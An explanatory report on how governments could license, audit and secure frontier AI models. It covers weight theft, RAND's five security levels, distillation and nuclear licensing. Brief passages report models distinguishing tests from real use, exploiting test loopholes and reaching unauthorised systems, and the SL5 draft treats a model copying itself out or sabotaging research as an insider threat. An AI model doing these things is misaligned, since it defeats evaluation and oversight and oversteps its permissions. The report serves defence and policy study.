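# Licensing, audits and security requirements for powerful AI models

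## What licences, audits and security rules each control

A government that wants to control who can use or copy a powerful AI model has three main legal tools. A licensing regime makes it illegal to train or release the model without an authority's permission. In an audit, someone who did not build the developer's safeguards checks them and reports whether they meet stated requirements. Security rules require the developer to protect the model from theft. Governments have long used such tools to regulate nuclear plants, dangerous pathogens and aircraft, and they are now starting to apply them piecemeal to AI.

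Most of the laws and proposals concern "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. There is no agreed cutoff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the best. California's law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, instead uses a threshold for computing power of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

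### The weights

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The California statute defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Smith explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) that before training the numbers are random and the model can do nothing. After training on huge amounts of data, the same model can write software or pass a bar exam.

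Producing that file costs far more than using it. In a study of how to secure weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These are 2024 prices, but the gap explains why security rules for AI concentrate on one file. Someone who obtains the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, which is the structure of the calculation that uses the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights anyway. The file's size helps the defender a little, because frontier models run to terabytes and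 a transfer that large is easier to notice or block.

### Four routes to a model

Most people use a frontier model through the developer's service. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls, and users send requests through a website or through an API, which lets other software connect to the model. The developer can see and filter these requests, and can close accounts. Anthropic recently found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system that the company monitors. Some users get round the filters, but the developer can quickly change them.

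Staff and partners can have more direct access to a model's weights than other users do. In October 2023 OpenAI said that it gave the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models to nobody outside the company except Microsoft, its technology partner, and served everyone else through the API, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Few people inside a company need a copy of the weights. RAND points out that most uses of the weights do not require the ability to read them in full, so a developer can give its engineers an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it.

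Limiting who receives a model's weights can fail if a single recipient leaks them. In February 2023 Meta announced its language model LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023).

Security rules exist to prevent the theft of a model's weights. An outsider could break into the network, or an insider could misuse their access, and either could act before release, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as training has made them useful. It is not publicly known how well the leading companies could resist such theft. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI,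 Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify the report.

Finally, the developer may publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Many developers do this. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. For example, CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents recently broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on advanced closed models had wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

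Theft and publication, unlike the other two routes, are irreversible. A developer can close an account or take back an employee's access, but it cannot reach a copy on someone else's computer. Whoever holds that copy can also remove most of the safeguards. Some, such as request monitoring and answer filters, are separate programs on the developer's machines, so the new holder can simply run the model without them. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and further training can undo that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove. According to the paper, the hardest safeguard to remove is filtering dangerous material out of the data before training, so that the model never learns it.

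Theft and publication of a model's weights are both irreversible, but they require different legal tools. A duty to guard the weights addresses theft, which happens against the developer's will. Publication is the developer's own decision, and RAND observes that securing particular copies has no value once the weights are public. A state that wants to prevent the publication of a particular model therefore needs some power to forbid it, however good the developer's security is.

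Guarding one model's weights doesn't stop another company from training an equally capable model. Anderljung and colleagues found in 2023 that others commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years, and Casper and colleagues now estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Guarding weights therefore delays the spread of a capability, and the length of the delay depends partly on how many other developers come under the same rules.

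### One release, seven procedures

Suppose a company has finished training a model and plans to sell access to it starting in March. The law might require any of the following before the launch.

| Procedure | What happens in the example | Can the release go ahead without anyone's approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company enters itself, and perhaps the model, on an authority's list | Yes |
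| Notification | The company tells the authority that this release is coming | Yes |
| Licence | The company applies, and the authority grants permission, refuses it or attaches conditions | No |
| Certification | A recognised body attests that the company or the model meets a published standard | Yes, unless a law or a customer insists on the certificate |
| Evaluation | Testers measure what the model can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network | Yes, unless a rule ties the release to the result |
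| Audit | Outsiders compare the company's claims, records and practices with stated requirements and report a finding | Yes, unless a rule ties the release to the finding |
| Inspection | Officials use legal powers to enter the premises and demand records | Yes, unless the officials can also order a halt |

The names are a less reliable guide than the last column. Smith, for example, describes a licensing system in which developers "register with a government body", which then requires them to follow certain practices. It counts as licensing because the March release would be unlawful until the authority agreed to it.

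The California statute does not require developers to get approval before releasing a new frontier model, but they must publish a report on it before or at release. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. In AGORA's copy of the text, they must have such security practices and describe them, and must not make materially false statements about them. The statute does not specify how strong an attacker the practices must withstand.

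People most often confuse evaluation with audit. If a company's testers report that its model cannot break into a well-defended network, that is an evaluation. An auditor would check whether the testers used the version that customers will get, who chose the tests, whether anyone left out a bad result, and whether the number of employees able to copy the weights matches the company's security policy. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They also use "evaluation" more broadly, for measurements of organisations as well as models. They look beyond the model because much of the risk arises from the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions, and because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer.

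Relying on evaluations alone is also risky. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

An inspector may look at the same records as an auditor. Auditors usually work under a contract with the company, but the authority sends inspectors under its own powers, and the company cannot refuse the visit.

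### What the permission covers

An authority can license a company, a model, a facility or an activity. To license a company, as it would a bank, it judges whether the organisation is fit to do this kind of work at all. The licence then covers every model the company makes, and withdrawing it is so drastic that the authority may hesitate. Licensing each model allows closer scrutiny, but developers keep altering models after release, so the law has to define when an altered model needs a new application. Licensing a facility, such as the data centre that holds the weights during training, suits security rules because guards, locks and network defences protect a particular site. A licence for an activity could cover, for example, training above a certain size or publishing weights.

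A single model could involve several licences. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would apply for a licence to train a model there and then for another to offer the finished model to customers. Security conditions could apply at each stage.

Under the California statute, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Releasing a chatbot and publishing the model's weights both count, although the company can later withdraw the chatbot but not the weights. A licensing law with the same definition would need separate conditions for the two.

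A licence required only for release also comes late. The authority could make it conditional on how the company trained the model, but if somebody stole the weights during training, refusing the licence would not stop the thief from using them. Anderljung and colleagues give this as a reason to consider licensing development as well. They add that companies use models internally and in small trials long before any formal release, and that some models may never go on general release. They would still confine licences to the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, because premature rules could hold back a young field and strengthen the companies already in it.

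### Why each tool needs the others

An authority that grants licences without audits or inspections of its own knows only what the applicant has written. Brundage and colleagues describe this as companies "checking their own homework", and attribute the problem more to incentives than to dishonesty. A firm deciding whether its model is safe enough is also competing on capability and market share, and its safety staff may be pressed to narrow their tests or sign off early. The authority could do the checking itself if it had the staff, but Smith, writing about the American federal government in 2024, found that machine learning expertise was concentrated in industry and universities.

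The licence therefore depends on the audit and can only be as reliable as the audit is. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and only at the highest could the auditor rule out serious deception. No one in AI achieves more than the first level today, and the top two are not yet feasible. If our company's licence required a clean audit before March, that audit would give the authority much less than proof.

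Audits have a different weakness when nobody can compel developers to undergo them or act on the findings. Developers now grant outsiders access mostly through private contracts, and can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what is made public. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits complement regulation but cannot replace it, and that companies need strong incentives to meet the auditors' standards. The state need not supply all of these incentives, since insurers, investors and large customers can also insist on an audit. Outside scrutiny can help even when it is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers fixed them. But a fix that takes a few days is easy to accept. If a finding would justify a delay of months while competitors carry on, a company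 that is free to ignore the auditor has a strong commercial reason to do so.

Licences and audits both stop working if a model is stolen. The licence binds the company but not whoever holds the stolen copy, and the audit report describes monitoring and filters that the copy no longer has. Security rules in turn depend on audits, because without them outsiders have only the company's word about its security. But audits and regulation also create security risks, because auditors need deep access to confidential material and regulators accumulate sensitive files, and secrets can leak from either. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items only on site, to part of the audit team, under strict confidentiality terms. Anderljung and colleagues propose that regulators collect and keep only what they need.

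### Five questions for any regime

Regimes for reactors, viruses, aircraft and software look very different on paper. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who needs permission, and for what: the company, the model or other product, the facility or the activity? If nobody does, what must they report, and to whom?
2. Who checks, who chooses and pays the checker, and how much can the checker see?
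3. What must the regulated party protect, and against how strong an attacker?
4. What follows a failure? The answer may be a fine, a refusal, an order to stop or the loss of the licence, and a power that an authority has never used may count for little.
5. What does the record show? This is the hardest to answer for security. Someone who steals a file leaves the original where it was, so a regime with no known thefts may have prevented them or may have missed them.

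## RAND's five security levels for model weights

A law that orders developers to protect their model weights has to state how strong an attacker the protection must withstand. Otherwise a company could comply with little more than passwords and a locked door. RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, provides a scale for this, with five classes of attacker and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. For each level, it lists the minimum measures a developer would need.

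### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the others were national security officials, security specialists from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers also searched academic papers, government documents and press reports for real attacks.

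*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, or attack vectors. The list includes a vector if there was evidence of its use in the real world, if several experts vouched for uses that were never made public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. The vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running code without permission, using stolen logins, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy on a weaker server. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping on or reaching into isolated networks, physical intrusion, tampering through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing staff.

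The experts then estimated each class of attacker's chance of succeeding with each vector in a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. Bribery scored 1 for amateurs and opportunists, 4 for organised criminals and ordinary state operations, and 5 for a state's top-priority operations. Getting a spy hired scored 1 for all non-state attackers, 3 for ordinary state operations and 5 for top-priority ones.

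RAND first used these scores to assign each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack vector it counters. Defences against bribery therefore start at SL3, and defences against planted job candidates start at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
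| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, two-step login, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, hardware login keys, a break-in test by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies, hardened interfaces, an insider programme |
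| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, guards at every access route |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections, armed guards, formally verified hardware |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The upper rows of the table are more reliable than the lower ones because the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued only about details of SL3, but disagreed fundamentally on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND suspects that the scores understate the threat, because the public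 learns of only some attacks and the most advanced ones often go unnoticed for years.

### What the developer has to do

At SL1 a developer can keep its weights with an ordinary cloud provider. At SL2 the developer can't keep copies on laptops and must keep track of copies on its network. At SL3 the weights are in a few centrally managed places, on machines that the developer doesn't use for anything less secure, and researchers can't make another copy on their own. Several people, including a senior executive, have to approve a full copy for a new data centre. RAND considers this centralisation a precondition for many other defences, since a thief needs only one badly guarded copy.

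RAND also limits the number of people with access. At SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a connection that restricts output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may copy them. No outside service gets access. The experts disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted on limits in the low tens, while others called limits that low unnecessary or infeasible.

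RAND describes three ways to let staff use the weights without being able to take them away. The security team can approve a small set of functions, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer. It can let researchers run any code on a machine that releases very little data. Or it can have them work in a room that has no network connections and that nobody may enter or leave with an electronic device. The approved functions need careful design, because even a function that returns only one weight could let someone collect them all by calling it repeatedly. In 2024 many popular tools for debugging models or studying their inner workings gave users full access to the weights, so SL3 would change how researchers work.

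The weights are also exposed while the model is running, because the chip has to decrypt them. Confidential computing confines the decrypted weights to a protected area of the hardware, which runs only code that the developer has audited and signed. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial products still aren't designed to stop physical attacks, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory.

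Some employees need access to the weights, so SL3 includes an insider-threat programme. The company checks everyone's background, screens people with access every six months, and trains staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases, people around them had noticed something concerning before the arrest. At SL4, people with direct access would come under a programme as strict as the US military's for staff who work with nuclear weapons.

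Outsiders test these defences. At SL2, an accredited firm reviews the system and tries to break in before the company may consider it secure. At SL3, the company hires an elite team, funds it well, and gives it the system's design, its code and an employee's login, so that the team can act as an insider would. At SL4, the team must have experience with foreign intelligence services. The company also checks that data can't get out by placing software next to the weights and having it constantly try to send data out.

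RAND expects some defences to fail. States hold stocks of "zero-days", software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about, and can use them without warning. The higher levels therefore require independent layers of defence, each able to stop an attack if all the others fail. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if any one layer fails.

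### Worked example: limiting outgoing data

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would fill a file of 8 trillion bits. How long that file takes to copy over a network depends on the speed of the outgoing connection, which the developer can cap with hardware, such as a cable with limited capacity.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy the whole file | Time at four bits per parameter |
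|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days |
| 5 percent of the file's size a year (about 12.7 kilobits a second) | 20 years | 10 years |

The slower connection gives the security team three months to notice a theft that would otherwise take an evening. But a patient thief would still get the whole model. RAND's suggested threshold for SL4, in the last row, is about 80 times stricter, though RAND says setting it accurately will take more research.

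The last column matters because a thief may not need the full file. Models still perform decently with only four bits per parameter. Many models also divide their work among specialised parts, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the thief can use both shortcuts, the 93 days shrink to about 12. RAND therefore advises developers to set the cap as if the file were at least ten times smaller.

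Some of RAND's own figures are looser than this. At SL5, up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, and several people must review and approve any transfer. The model in the example could be moved out within that allowance in 20 months, or 10 months at four bits per parameter, so the reviewers provide more of the protection than the cap does.

A strict cap also restricts legitimate use. For the example model, a cap of 5 percent a year allows all the users of one installation together roughly 1,600 characters of text a second. About 70 users reading four words a second would use that up. A company could run many installations, each with its own guarded copy, but that costs money and multiplies the places to defend. RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about output limits. Some thought them very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective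 and harmful to it.

The cap only stops people from sending the weights out through the capped connection. A thief could still carry off a storage device or find a copy elsewhere, and an intruder could use the model on the developer's own machines. The cap also doesn't protect small secrets, such as the model's architecture, or stop customers from learning from the model's answers.

### Copying a model through its answers

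In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on its answers. The new model has its own weights but imitates the original, at least in the areas the questions covered. The original weights file never leaves the developer's servers. RAND counts distillation among its 38 attack vectors, along with model extraction, in which an attacker works out the original weights from the model's outputs. For extraction, it cites a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

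The main defence against copying is to watch how customers use the model. At SL3 the developer limits how fast each account can get answers and looks for unusual volumes and patterns of questions. It also has to look across accounts, because someone copying the model can spread the questions over many fake users. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the answers or suspends the account. At SL4 it also makes small random changes to the outputs so that they are less useful for copying. RAND considers defences specific to AI less reliable than most of its other measures, and its experts agreed that they were very uncertain how feasible the attacks are.

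A law that only requires developers to guard their weights doesn't prevent distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. The copier may be a paying customer who gets those answers through the developer's normal service. To address this, regulators would need rules about how developers serve customers, such as a duty to monitor for copying, and they would still have to judge how much querying by a customer is too much.

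### The draft standard for SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The contributors listed in the acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, although being listed doesn't imply that they endorse everything in the draft.

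The draft describes the attacker more concretely than RAND's definition does. It requires the developer to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything publicly known, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

To achieve this, the developer would move its most sensitive work onto a network with no outside connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and staff must move anything larger on encrypted physical media. The rooms follow the American government's specifications for handling its most sensitive intelligence. Wireless devices are banned, and the rooms have shielding against radio emissions and double doors that stop anyone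 from slipping in behind a colleague. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

Much of Thiergart and colleagues' draft is unfinished. They don't yet give a figure for the cap on outgoing data. They acknowledge that the cap only works if the weights are much larger than the outputs researchers need, and that it may make training one model across several sites infeasible. They also don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time, or whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. The draft requires developers to screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model, but they concede that current methods don't work against sophisticated attackers.

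The design also costs a company revenue, because the company can't sell online access to a model kept on a network with no internet connection. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company close to automating its own AI research, which they expect to earn more from using the model internally than from selling access to it. RAND had hoped that companies could meet SL5 and still serve the public by keeping the weights in sealed devices that allow only a few fixed operations, but in 2024 it knew of no such device.

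### Secrets smaller than a model

Someone who can't steal a model might steal the knowledge needed to build one. In July 2026 RAND extended its framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies 44 attack vectors in nine categories and proposes five levels of protection, again matched to the five classes of attacker.

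Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. A few lines of code or a short conversation can be enough to reveal one, so limiting outgoing data is useless. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know a complete technique and each employee learns only what their work requires. The third level calls for formal classification of secrets, much like that used by governments. The top two levels could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

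Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let developers decide which insights deserve this protection. A government that wanted to make that decision itself would find insights harder to regulate than weights. It can define a model's weights as a particular file and require a company to account for every copy, but a duty to protect insights would regulate what researchers may tell one another, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs.

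### Where developers stand, and the cost of going further

The public evidence on developers' current security is weak. The press report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 is unconfirmed. RAND writes in its 2026 report on insights that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" practices close to its lower levels, but this is a guess about the industry and doesn't confirm any particular company's security.

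Companies' security promises are easier to check than their defences. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, looked at what two developers had committed to in 2025. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, although SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI did not commit to concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A company may do more than it promises, and both may have changed their plans since.

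RAND's staffing figures give some idea of the cost of moving up a level. SL3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's workforce, whichever is larger. SL4 requires about 100 people, including at least ten with first-hand experience of state-level hacking. At SL4 the security team can also veto product decisions, even commercially important ones. RAND doubts that standard cloud services could meet the requirements, so a developer that rents its computers might have to stop using those services.

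The estimates for SL5 are much higher. Nevo expects full-scale secure data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars, and thinks nobody is likely to build one without the American government's support. He proposes a national programme of two to three years, starting with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. The government would own the full-scale facilities that follow and operate them with companies.

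Nevo also explains that companies are unlikely to do enough on their own, because they bear only part of the damage from a theft and because a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind competitors that don't. A legal requirement that bound every company would address both problems.

### Could a law require a security level?

RAND intends its five levels to inform security teams' decisions and calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." In a separate study of sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND found that making companies comply with security standards requires four things: capable institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The five levels provide a draft of the security requirements, and a legislature would have to create the rest.

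The levels are hard to verify because RAND defines each one by the attackers it should stop. An SL3 system is one that can "likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, and no auditor can observe that directly. Auditors can instead check the measures RAND lists for each level. Some checks are easy, such as whether only 20 people can copy the weights, whether critical updates reach employees' devices within two days, or how much data a cable can carry. SL3 also includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a government list that already applies to American defence contractors, so auditors would have some practice with them. Other requirements call for judgement, and two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether four layers of defence are independent.

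Break-in tests come closer to measuring the result, but they are better at showing that a system is insecure than that it is secure. If the testers fail to get in, the auditor learns only that this team couldn't do it with this budget. The problem is worst at the highest security levels, because commercial testers can't reproduce the methods of a major intelligence service. Nevo therefore wants the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter. In the SL5 draft, by contrast, the company's own security chief or site manager certifies its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance. A regulator would find it hard to rely on such a certificate when deciding whether to grant a licence.

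A fixed list would also go out of date. RAND expected its advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly, and warned that output limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. Nevo expects AI to strengthen less well-resourced attackers, so a criminal group might soon be able to do what only a state could when RAND's experts gave their scores. A company could then comply with every item on the SL3 list and still be vulnerable to the attackers SL3 is supposed to stop.

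A statute could name the class of attacker that companies must defend against and let an agency update the list of required measures. RAND's discussion of existing standards suggests why the law needs both. Companies can comply with very flexible rules and still be insecure, while very detailed rules can distract them from the weaknesses of their own systems. A general security duty, like the one in the European Union's AI Act, leaves more of these decisions to regulators and later guidance. Because the experts disagreed so much about SL4 and SL5, a detailed list would be easiest to justify at SL2 or SL3.

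Even a perfectly enforced level would cover only the theft of weights. RAND left out sabotage, for example, in which an attacker secretly alters a model and leaves it in place. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden flaw to use in wartime, which wouldn't reduce the company's profits in the meantime. The SL5 draft does include protection against tampering, and it treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a kind of insider. In 2026, models under test at leading developers did reach outside systems that they had no permission to enter. Thiergart and colleagues expect most of their defences against states to also help against a model that works against its developer, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for that threat.

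## Nuclear licensing: security as a condition of operating

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants, inspects them and sets their security rules. A company must have an NRC license to run a reactor, and to get one it needs an approved plan for defending the plant. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the NRC as one of three examples of how a government could approve AI models.

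### From application to shutdown order

A company can apply for a construction permit first and an operating licence later, or for a combined licence that covers both. It submits an analysis of the reactor's safety, along with plans for guarding the site, training the guards and protecting the computers. NRC staff review these and send back questions. An independent committee of experts also reviews the reactor's safety, but the NRC doesn't consider physical security part of the committee's job, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Opponents of the plant can contest the application at a hearing.

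The licence requires the company to follow its approved security plan. The company may change the plan without the NRC's prior approval only if the change doesn't make the plan less effective.

Some security duties begin before the plant runs. Under the rules in force in mid-2026, the company must have a full screening programme in place before nuclear fuel enters the protected area. It checks the criminal and credit history of everyone who will have unescorted access, has a psychologist assess them, and trains staff to report worrying behaviour. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes moving the deadline to the day workers start loading fuel into the reactor, because fresh fuel poses little extra risk until then. Model weights become worth stealing during training, so an AI developer would need its screening in place much earlier.

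Once the plant is running, NRC resident inspectors observe its security daily, and specialists from regional offices examine samples of the work in more depth. The NRC grades most problems they find as green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious. If a problem is green, the company only has to correct it. Worse grades lead to extra inspections and, in serious cases, an order to shut down. The NRC can also fine a company, or modify, suspend or revoke its licence.

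### The attacker a plant must defeat

The NRC's "design basis threat", in its rules since 1979, specifies the kind of attack a plant must withstand. RAND's classes of attacker serve the same purpose for model weights. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to destroy. They may come in one group or several, with automatic weapons and explosives. They may have help from an insider, who might only pass on information or might disable alarms and join the attack. Plants must also withstand vehicle bombs and cyberattacks.

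The public text doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs. The NRC shares those details with licensees in confidence because the information would help someone plan an attack.

Power plants have to prevent sabotage. Two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, handle uranium or plutonium that could be used in a bomb, so they also have to prevent theft.

According to the NRC, the design basis threat focuses on attackers who don't work for a state. Under a separate rule, licensees don't have to defend their plants against an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. This is reasonable for a power plant, because a state that attacked one would risk starting a war, and the armed forces exist to deter that. But a state can steal model weights in secret. An AI rule with the same limit would not cover the most capable thieves, and would require security only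 up to about RAND's SL3.

### Mock attacks

The NRC tests a plant's defences by having a team carry out a mock attack on it. A 2005 addition to the Atomic Energy Act, now in the U.S. Code (2014), requires these "force-on-force" exercises at least every three years at the types of facility the NRC selects. The NRC must also mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results. Before September 11, 2001, the NRC inspected each plant this way only about once every eight years, according to an NRC fact sheet.

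The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the inspections worked in 2025. Inspectors first walked around the site, learned where the guards would be, and tried out attacks on a mock-up of the plant. They then worked with members of the US Special Operations Command to plan attacks on possible weaknesses. A mock adversary force carried out these plans with simulated weapons and explosives. At power plants, it tried to "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. The plant's normal guards stayed on duty while a second security force defended against the mock attack.

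The NRC ran 33 exercises in 2025, at power plants and one of the fuel factories. It rated the defence effective in 30. In another, the defenders prevented the worst outcome, but only after the attackers had "destroyed" some of their targets. The NRC rated the defence ineffective in the remaining two.

Between 2018 and 2025 the NRC rated eight exercises ineffective, with no more than two in any year. It graded all eight green, the least serious grade. The plants may have fixed the weaknesses quickly, but the NRC keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the grades were too lenient.

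These exercises aren't fully realistic, since the plant knows that an attack is coming. But they show whether guards, alarms and barriers work together, which a checklist inspection can't show. The break-in tests that RAND recommends for AI developers serve the same purpose. They could be more realistic in one respect, because testers can try to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights, while nobody can set off real explosives at a reactor.

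The NRC plans to hand much of the testing over to the plants. In April 2026 the commission's secretary told the staff to switch to observing a single licensee-run exercise after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC would also stop providing the mock attackers and their equipment. A plant that plans its own test has an interest in passing it, so the NRC will find it harder to satisfy the law's conflict-of-interest clause.

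### Counting uranium and protecting computers

Guards can miss a theft, so the NRC also requires licensees to account for their nuclear material. Power plants must compare their records with a physical inventory at least once a year, and the two fuel factories must do so every six months. The factories hold some of their material as powder, liquid or scrap, which they have to weigh and analyse because they can't count it like fuel rods. If the measured amount differs from the records by more than measurement error can explain, the factory must investigate and tell the NRC.

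Taking inventory can't reveal the theft of model weights, because copying a file leaves nothing missing. Nuclear regulators who miss a theft can still discover it at the next inventory, but an AI developer has to notice the copying itself, for example through access logs or unusual outgoing traffic. Mark and Scher compare nuclear material to AI chips, which can be counted, rather than to weights.

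The NRC's 2009 cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires plants to protect the computers and networks they use for safety, security and emergency response against any cyberattack within the design basis threat. The rule sets this goal, and plants can follow approved guides to meet it. In 2025, when the rule was 16 years old, cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the NRC's 61 security findings at power plants. The NRC expects fewer cybersecurity findings as the plants' programmes mature.

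The rule is an imperfect model for protecting weights because it is mainly meant to keep attackers from interfering with a plant's equipment, for instance by disabling alarms or cooling, whereas an AI developer also has to stop people from copying a file. The nuclear rules on "safeguards information", such as the details of a plant's defences, are a closer match. As of mid-2026, licensees must store this information on computers that aren't connected to a network. The NRC has proposed letting them view it over a network with the NIST SP 800-171 controls, which RAND includes in SL3. The NRC argues that the current requirement places a heavy burden on reactor designers and is stricter than the threat from non-state attackers justifies.

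### What inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a hole in the steel about the size of a football. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water inside. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and depended on its emergency systems to keep the core from melting.

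There had been signs for years. Boric acid had built up on the lid, and the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, hadn't cleaned it off completely or inspected all the metal underneath. Rust particles clogged the radiation monitors' filters, so workers had to replace the filters far more often than usual. The NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer at the time. Its inspectors at the site had information about some of these problems in 2000 but didn't recognise how serious they were.

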